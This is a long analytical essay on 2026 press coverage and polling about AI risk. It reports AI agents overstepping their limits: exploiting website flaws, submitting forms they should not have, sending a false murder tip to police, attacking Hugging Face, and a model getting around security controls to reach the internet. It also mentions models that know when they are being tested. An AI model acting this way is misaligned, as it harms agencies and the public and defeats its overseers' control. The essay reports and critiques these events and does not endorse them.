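In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the outside research lab Transluce found signs that agents, probably OpenAI's, had also tried a crude attack on the Education Department's site and failed. Transluce's finding shows that outsiders can sometimes detect such behaviour without an invitation from the developer.

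On the morning of 9 October, the Philadelphia police announced that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Anthropic had told the model to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It came across a page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police system had marked the message as spam, so nobody wasted time on it.

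Anthropic published its own report the same day, describing agents that had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and got around limits on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The Insider reports that agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and that officials did not process them. Engadget describes another case, in which a model got data from a state agency without paying the usual fee.

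The wording of the coverage depended a good deal on whose account the reporter followed. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary used Anthropic's mild term, "unintended", and quoted its claim of "minimal real-world impact". The White House called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent". Engadget reported in its headline that agents had tried to break into government websites, which fits the cases where they exploited software flaws but not those involving the murder tip or the visa forms. Anthropic's claim about the impact seems right for the cases anyone has described in detail, but outsiders could not check it for the rest because the company did not name the organisations involved.

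The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The delay was longer than that. The model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic told the police in the week of 9 October, about 80 days later, which is close to the Medicare figure. This time the White House also gave a discovery date, stating that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice and another one to three weeks to tell the police.

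Axios reported in October that Anthropic had withheld information about the incidents on government sites. Anthropic did withhold the agencies' names, which it says it did at the request of some of them, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also knew about the incidents for a week or more before it told the White House. But Anthropic says it notified every agency involved, and a company might reasonably need some days to check old transcripts before accusing its own model of fraud. The known dates don't show that it meant to keep the incidents secret. OpenAI disclosed its connection to the Hugging Face break-in more quickly, a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

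*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the news in Axios that the administration would require AI companies to report such incidents. Reporting had been voluntary until then, which a member of Congress had complained about to The Indian Express after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Business Times, the companies must notify the affected parties and deal with the problem. Neither step informs the public, and an agency that receives a notice can still ask the developer not to name it. In that case, the public will learn of the incident only if the agency issues a press release, as the Philadelphia police did.

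## The extinction warning of September 2026 and the coverage that followed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after about four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Wall Street Journal reported the resignation as an exclusive, and Coxon gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He added that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself.

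Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on how people can supervise very capable models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported the three statements together the next day.

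Marks's remark gave some support to Coxon's claim that executives voice fears in private but soften them for the press. But Marks did not mention what executives tell reporters, so that part of the claim still depended mostly on Coxon.

By Wednesday Coxon was on Fox News, telling Bret Baier that countries had no choice but to cooperate on AI. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* lists Variety, TIME and NBC News among the outlets that ran the story. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called his warning the first about AI to go truly mainstream. Part of her evidence was that a friend who covers the arts for a local newsroom had asked her what to do about the apocalypse.

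On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but he did not ask them to stop. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each developer, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach agreements with countries such as China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

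Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Only Altman's endorsement came with a commitment that anyone could later check. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Axios described nine startling hours in which the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* was more careful, pointing out that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the whole plan.

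Outlook India made a worse mistake elsewhere, describing the attack on Hugging Face as something an agent did in "a joint project" between that company and OpenAI. The Indian Express called the attack an experiment. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, and a reader who thought it had taken part would have trouble seeing why the incident worried Amodei. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* correctly described the incident as an unauthorised cyberattack.

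### Where the 10% came from

The four Anthropic warnings differed in what they predicted and in how soon.

| Who | What could happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone (more than 10% likely) | Within ten years |
| Marks | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | In the next few years |
| Amodei | Agents set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Within six to 12 months |

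Some of the coverage conflated the forecasts. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), in the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, attached Hubinger's deadline to Coxon's warning in its headline, which moved the danger from around 2030 to 2036. Amodei's forecast was the only one of the four that did not involve deaths. It was also the nearest in time and by far the easiest to test, since it will be clear by September 2027 whether such networks exist.

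Axios and Fortune both reported Hubinger's 10% without explaining how he had arrived at it, and his post gave no explanation either. It was a personal estimate. Such an estimate usually combines several judgements, and a reporter can ask about each of them. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer builds a superintelligent system within ten years, a 40% chance that its makers then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that this failure kills everyone:

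0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%

Someone who accepted the first and last of these but put the chance of losing control at 4% would end up at 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has reported Hubinger's. But an interviewer who asked him for them would have learned where he and his critics disagree, which we can't tell from "more than 10%".

Comparing Hubinger's figure with other people's would also have helped readers of the September stories, who might have thought him either a lone eccentric or representative of his whole profession. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was also 10%, but that question had no ten-year deadline and included a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. Hubinger was therefore somewhat more worried than a typical AI researcher.

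A single percentage also rests on an unstated assumption about what people will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the obvious follow-up question for Hubinger is whether his 10% assumed that the race would continue as it was.

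One sceptic, the computer scientist Newport, did ask what sort of machine could do the killing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he explained how an agent works. An ordinary program sends a language model a description of the goal and the current state of affairs, carries out whatever the model suggests, notes the result and repeats. Millions of programmers use agents like this safely. The dangerous ones, he argued, are a small group that have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few limits on what they may do, and days to work without supervision. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He wants the companies to stop making this kind more powerful, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

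Newport's explanation is clearer than anything in the news reports, but it does not quite answer Hubinger, who was writing about future superintelligence. They disagree about whether today's methods lead to it, and Newport states his view in a sentence without arguing for it. His distinction between safe and dangerous agents also looks less clear after the false murder tip, which came from a model that was only doing example tasks. Newport's title is unfair because Hubinger had warned of a danger, not threatened anyone. Nothing in the posts Newport quotes supports his claim that the researchers had declared no interest in stopping.

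Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was more useful to a reporter than his percentage, because a named senior employee was directly answering the fourth of the five questions, whether a developer's plan would keep future systems under control. The natural next story was what Anthropic had tried and why it had not been enough, but Axios and Fortune did not pursue it in their accounts of the posts.

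### Why this warning spread

Other insiders had said similar things and drawn far less attention. Writing in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the view counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days.

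X can count the same person more than once in these figures, and it counts a post that someone scrolls past the same as one they read. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, treated views as people, reporting for the Associated Press that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". Lichtenberg similarly wrote of 100 million accounts. Still, the gap is so large that the way X counts views is unlikely to explain it.

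Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. People who already distrusted the industry were ready to believe the worst of it. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of the year, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, had moved to pause or restrict them.

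This explanation is plausible but incomplete. By Lichtenberg's account, opinion on data centres turned in February and March. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The public was just as hostile to data centres then, and the signatories were far more senior than Coxon, yet Lichtenberg found that the political response was much greater in September. Many people also object to data centres because of their electricity bills rather than a fear of extinction.

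Forlini suggested some other causes in the same magazine on the same day. One was that the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The others were Coxon's great confidence and Hubinger's almost immediate agreement. The attack had happened before the July letter too, but that letter asked for policy tools. Coxon wrote that people building AI thought it could kill everyone within a few years, and Hubinger, a colleague with no obvious reason to help him, agreed and gave a number.

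Lichtenberg understates this difference in content. He calls Leike's 2024 post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it, about safety coming second to "shiny products", sounds like a complaint about management. Coxon was also one man who gave up money to speak, and television can use a personal story like that more easily than a list of 1,100 names.

Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Chance, such as which accounts share a post first, may decide which warning spreads. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton. But the theory fits almost anything that becomes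 popular, and it cannot explain why this warning spread unless someone traces who shared it and when.

Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics said frightening people was a way to advertise how powerful the companies' products were. Coxon had anticipated this criticism, writing in his first post that the warning was not a marketing stunt.

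He said in Axios' *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, which requires six months of employment. TechSpot (2026) dates his move to Anthropic to July, which would make his stay even shorter, but either way he left without the shares. He did keep equity in OpenAI. If critics are right that fear makes AI companies look more valuable, he could have gained a little from that equity, although accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems an unlikely way to raise its value.

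Coxon's sacrifice is not evidence of the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who had not resigned. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful developer, and a marketing department would not choose the words "we do not yet have a plan" to promote that image. Axios added that it had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and that they had become more frightened. Readers cannot check that, but it is hard to see why people would keep up a sales pitch in private for that long.

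The companies' actions are better evidence than their words, and OpenAI and Anthropic acted differently. On the day of Amodei's essay, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its share sale. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A company would not normally withhold its newest product just to impress investors, but OpenAI may have wanted to avoid another scandal, so these decisions are evidence of caution and not of a belief that AI could cause extinction. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November and raised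 $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was winning that competition, with two profitable quarters in a row and talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead, which is a reason to want someone else to set the pace even if Amodei is sincere.

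Reporters did not separate the question of whether Amodei is sincere from whether his proposals would protect Anthropic from competitors. His sincerity is mostly a matter for a profile writer, but the effect on competitors depends on the proposals' wording, which a reporter can read.

### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

Several journalists complained that Coxon had given them nothing to investigate. Forlini asked for "receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots", a line from a reality television show. She wrote that Coxon had named no project that should stop and described no occasion when managers had ignored a danger. She also quoted two other journalists. Taylor Lorenz, who covers technology, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anybody because he had revealed no private information.

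Krietzberg's point is the strongest of these. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but in the article he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is much milder than his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent if he thinks that racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. That is an argument about the whole industry, but many readers will have taken it as an accusation about something Anthropic had done.

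Forlini was a little too harsh when she wrote that Coxon did not say what should be done. The day before, he had called on television for international cooperation, and his posts asked researchers to demand different working conditions. But neither suggestion was detailed enough for a legislator to act on. Forlini also valued what he had done, partly because other employees might now speak without feeling they needed proof.

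Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", and also that it would be reckless to ignore them. The first statement is too pessimistic. Coxon made two main claims, and reporters could check the first, that people building AI believe it might kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed under their own names that they believe this, and their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The second claim, that these people are right, is far harder to check, but reporters can investigate parts of it. Coxon told Axios that models now know when developers are testing them and think about it, which he called a daily fact of the work. Reporters could compare that with the developers' system cards and ask outside testers whether they see the same thing.

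Karl Bode, the most scathing critic, accused the press in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) of spreading an unsubstantiated claim by people who lacked the experience to make it. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he complained that The New York Times had told listeners that Coxon was part of a "rebellion" that would change everything. He was right that much of the coverage passed on a prediction without the reasons for it. Hugh Linehan made a milder version of this criticism in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), writing that the coverage left readers of The Irish Times and everyone else "uncomfortably short on answers".

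But Bode misreported what he was criticising. He wrote that Coxon expected software to gain full human-level awareness, and that Hubinger had estimated the chance of software becoming sentient and killing everyone. Neither man mentioned awareness or sentience in the posts that Axios, Fortune and the Associated Press quoted, and Bostrom's argument does not require a conscious machine either. When Bode wrote that there was "zero evidence", he was disputing a claim that the two men had not made in those posts. A reader who relied on him would have been as badly informed as one who read only the alarming headlines.

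His second article also noted a remark that most of the press had missed. Coxon had told Fox News that he agreed with Donald Trump that people had overplayed global warming doomsday scenarios. The remark is fair to mention, because Coxon asks the public to trust his judgement of a catastrophe. It may also have been flattery, since he was urging Trump to make a deal with China at the time. Either way, it has little bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks are right about AI.

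### Present harms and political sides

On 14 September Bode and Natasha Lennard of The Intercept both argued that talk of doomsday was hiding the harm AI already does. Bode's examples were insurers using software to deny people health care and employers using it against workers. He thought the press avoided such stories because they would mean writing about corruption and deregulation.

Some of the coverage fits this description. The Associated Press report on Coxon's resignation mentioned no harms other than loss of control and the summer's hacking incidents, but it was a short news item about one man's warning. Lichtenberg devoted several paragraphs to data centres and electricity prices because he thought that anger about them had helped the warning to spread. If he was right, the two worries were reinforcing each other, and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had found no sign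 that one weakens the other. Bode did not count how many stories about health insurance or labour appeared before and after 8 September, and without such a count nobody can tell whether editors dropped any.

On the other side of politics, Bernice Harvey, a retired technology entrepreneur, wrote in the conservative outlet The Blaze that The New York Times promoted the views of effective altruists and the interests of Anthropic. She compared its coverage of AI with its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Her article was online by 8 September, so it concerns reporting that preceded the Coxon story. Her best evidence is that the newspaper and Anthropic both favour restricting chip exports to China, but people can reach the same view for different reasons. She is wrong that the Times is silent on consumer protection, since it has reported at length on the deaths of teenagers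 who used chatbots.

The September coverage seems to have come from more than one political side. The Washington Times (2026), which is conservative, and Novara Media both reported Coxon's words without ridicule, and Fox News gave him airtime. The Daily Wire, also conservative, attacked the coverage as hysteria. Nearly all the outlets relied on a handful of posts by current and former employees of one company, and Harvey might have made a better case by writing about that reliance.

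### An impatient White House and a leaked bill

Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces" and responded to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times treated the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Despite Trump's dismissal of a slowdown, the White House had acted against a developer in June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

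On 16 October Politico reported, citing three people who knew about the effort, that Anthropic was quietly offering members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Anthropic confirmed this the same day. The draft was a much better opportunity for reporters than the September posts, because it showed in legal language what the company would accept.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend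 the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override certain state laws, including some of California's.

An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the draft would give the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The company told Reuters that the draft reflected a policy framework it had published earlier in the year. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Anthropic called the policies "sensible". In these answers, the company described the power that the bill would create but not how rarely the government could use it. The word "imminent" matters because a judge could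 reasonably find that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not imminent, and by the time the danger was, a court order might come too late.

AFP and CNA both reported the override of state laws alongside Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". That was good reporting, because it let readers compare the draft with the earlier promise. Anthropic could reply that the draft was the strong federal law it had in mind, in which case the dispute would be about whether the draft was strong.

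Many people who worry about AI criticized Anthropic's draft bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused the company of protecting its business at the expense of safety, though he admitted that he had not yet had time to read the text. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had read it, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, mainly because it gave the government less power to write new rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock suggested that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the events of June. Bullock thought the draft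 was better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information.

The charge that Anthropic wanted rules to suit itself fits this episode better than the charge that its warnings were marketing, since a company using fear to sell its products would be unlikely to quietly try to limit the regulator. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese edition with more on the company's critics, Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's main lobbyists later promised publicly to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. Politico's story therefore seems to have helped change what the company was asking for, which the Coxon coverage has not obviously done.

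### The announcements of 30 November

In late November Axios published a report based on interviews with about twenty Anthropic employees. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, summarised the report's main finding as an "internal consensus" among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. A consensus among some employees is hard to measure, and the sample was small for a company of Anthropic's size. But the subject was well chosen, because reporters had rarely asked what the builders of these systems want to happen.

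Amodei objected to the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. His own view does not contradict a report about what some of his staff believe. The phrase "free will" came from an Axios headline and made the dispute harder to follow, because someone could let an AI system run a power grid, or even a ministry, without giving up free will in any ordinary sense.

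On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to make later models more capable. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits step by step as their safeguards improved. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said its September pause had set it back against its competitors.

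Anthropic's delay was real but limited. UA.News found in the notes to the essay that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other staff were to follow. Moving that many people is harder to explain as publicity than changing a date. Reed Albergotti of Semafor suggested a financial motive, since each new model costs far more than the last and a slower race makes it easier for investors to see how a developer could turn a profit.

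Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, to $106.45, having earlier fallen below the offer price of $83. On the same day a broker began covering the shares with a favourable rating and a major index added them, so the rise cannot show what investors thought of the delay, though anyone who believes that warnings are marketing could cite it. It would help to know when Anthropic decided on the delay, because it had sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement.

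AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary that relied on a single Axios story, reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. This means that a company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, as UA.News paraphrases him, replied that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people were arguing about AI in the open, and business loses influence when the public is watching. Amodei wants the rules to cover only the companies at or near the front of AI development, which would spare most start-ups, but he left regulators to decide which companies qualify.

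The next day the legal and security site Lawfare released an interview with two reporters who cover AI, Jared Perlo of NBC News and Rocket Drew of The Information. The introduction to *Scaling Laws* (Drew, 2026) described their job as helping lawmakers, regulators and civil society keep track of a constantly changing field, and said the interview would cover the barriers they face and the stories that deserve more attention.

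The announcements contained at least two such stories. Amodei proposed that the law should at first make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, four to six times as long as Anthropic had required of itself. A reporter could ask why Anthropic had not set itself a longer wait. The reason may simply be that he does not want to fall behind competitors that do not wait at all. He also wrote that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Axios quoted that sentence without mentioning that Anthropic's draft from six weeks earlier would have overridden some state laws.

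## What opinion polls show about public awareness

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and by 13 September pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity. Polls can measure whether people have heard of a risk, worry about it, and rank it above other problems. News stories often treated these as the same thing, although someone can hear a warning without believing it, or believe it and still care more about losing a job.

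### Who had heard, and who was worried

Reuters and Ipsos came closest to measuring awareness. They questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending 20 September, and 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That figure may be too high, because people tend to overstate how much news they follow. Someone could also know that the companies wanted to slow down without knowing that extinction was one of the reasons.

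Most of the September polls measured worry. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and wrote that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams.

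The total depends heavily on the mildest of the three answers, "moderate", and falls to 37% without it. An AI researcher who put the chance at 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, could reasonably have ticked "moderate". "One day" also covers a longer period than the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger, which were about the next ten years at most.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the results, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. "Concerned" can reflect both how likely people think something is and how bad it would be, so a person who thinks extinction has a one in a thousand chance might still be somewhat concerned about it.

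CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). That worry covers much more than extinction, since an agent that shut down one hospital's computers would also harm people.

Support for holding AI back depended even more on the wording. In Politico's poll, 48% preferred a pause to continued development because AI was already "good enough". Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing down would be good. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for some kind of restraint therefore ranged from 48% to 77% across the three polls, all within two weeks.

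The range was even wider in 2023, when AI Impacts collected poll results on slowing AI down. When Public First included the current pace as an option, 39% chose it and 33% wanted to slow down. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately". Few people would argue against being deliberate, the alternative was speeding up, and respondents had just read brief arguments.

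### What people put first

Pollsters have to make people choose between concerns to learn which matters most to them. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two AI risks. Even after three weeks of news about machines escaping control, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published on 8 October, let people rate more than one concern as important. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job,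 though he also mentioned the *Terminator* films. If he had rated both dangers extremely important, the poll would not have shown which worried him more.

AI also ranks lower when people compare it with other possible causes of human extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes, and the most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). When researchers asked British adults to name three causes without a list, about 9% mentioned AI and 58% climate change. All these questions are about AI or extinction, so they don't measure how much AI worries people compared with everyday concerns such as the price of groceries.

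### Why 63% is not a rise from 53%

In October 2025 the press reported a YouGov figure of 53% on the danger AI poses to humanity. Politico's figure eleven months later was 63%. The two figures can't establish that fear rose by ten points in that time.

Chance is not the problem. Public First gave a margin of error of 2.2 points, which follows from the size of its sample:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,064) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

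If the firm drew many random samples of this size, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 2.2 points of what it would get by asking every adult in the country. When we compare two polls, their margins combine. Suppose YouGov had questioned 1,100 people, as it often does. Its own margin would be about 3 points, and the margin on the difference would be

√(2.2² + 3.0²) = 3.7 points

Ten points is well outside that, so the gap is probably not due to chance differences between the samples. But the pollsters asked different questions, and this calculation assumes they asked the same one.

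Changing a poll's question can easily change the result by ten points. Quinnipiac got 73% less than two weeks after Public First got 63%, a gap too large to be likely to reflect a real change in opinion. The differences were larger in 2023. In May, 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason. In July, about three in four told YouGov, in another poll for the AI Policy Institute, that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported. But when YouGov asked its own question about the end of the human race, 46% were concerned in April and 43% in November. Comparing the July 2023 figure with Public First's 63% would suggest that fear had fallen by about 12 points by September 2026, but the two polls worded their questions differently.

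The margin leaves out other errors too. The formula is meant for random samples, but YouGov draws its samples from volunteers on its panel and then weights them to resemble the population. If people who join such panels are unusually nervous about technology or fond of it, a bigger sample won't correct the bias. The margin also doesn't account for timing. Public First began its interviews the day after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, when the subject was as prominent as it had ever been.

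### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Pollsters can show a trend only by asking the same question in the same way more than once. Our World in Data points out that such figures are rare for AI because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

YouGov has the longest series on extinction, which asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) added two more results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares political groups in September 2026. YouGov (2026) also repeated questions about society and jobs, while Quinnipiac and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* have series on AI in general.

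| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% April, 43% November | 36% November–December | 37% March, 43% June | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | 34% December | 47% June | 46% April |
| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI (YouGov) | 35% July | 34% August | 35% June | 36% April |
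| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 44% April | 55% March, 53% September |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 56% April | 70% March |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News, voters) | 56% | – | 63% December | – |

Fear of extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. By June 2025 it had risen back to about its November 2023 level. The rise from March to June 2025 was only six points, close to what chance alone could produce with samples of about 1,100.

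Since then, concern seems to have risen mostly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure for liberals was 61%, while the figure for conservatives had hardly changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for The Economist that month.

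News stories about Politico's poll gave a different impression. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) stressed how closely Trump and Harris voters agreed, and 17% of each group did think destruction almost certain. But 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. The parties can be moving apart even if both contain many worried people.

Public opinion of AI in general worsened from late 2024 to early 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who said AI was likely to do harm rose from 44% to 55%. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) wrongly described this as an 11% increase; it was 11 percentage points, or a 25% increase. Concern rose earlier in the Pew Research Center's polls. The share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life jumped from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 50%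 in 2025.

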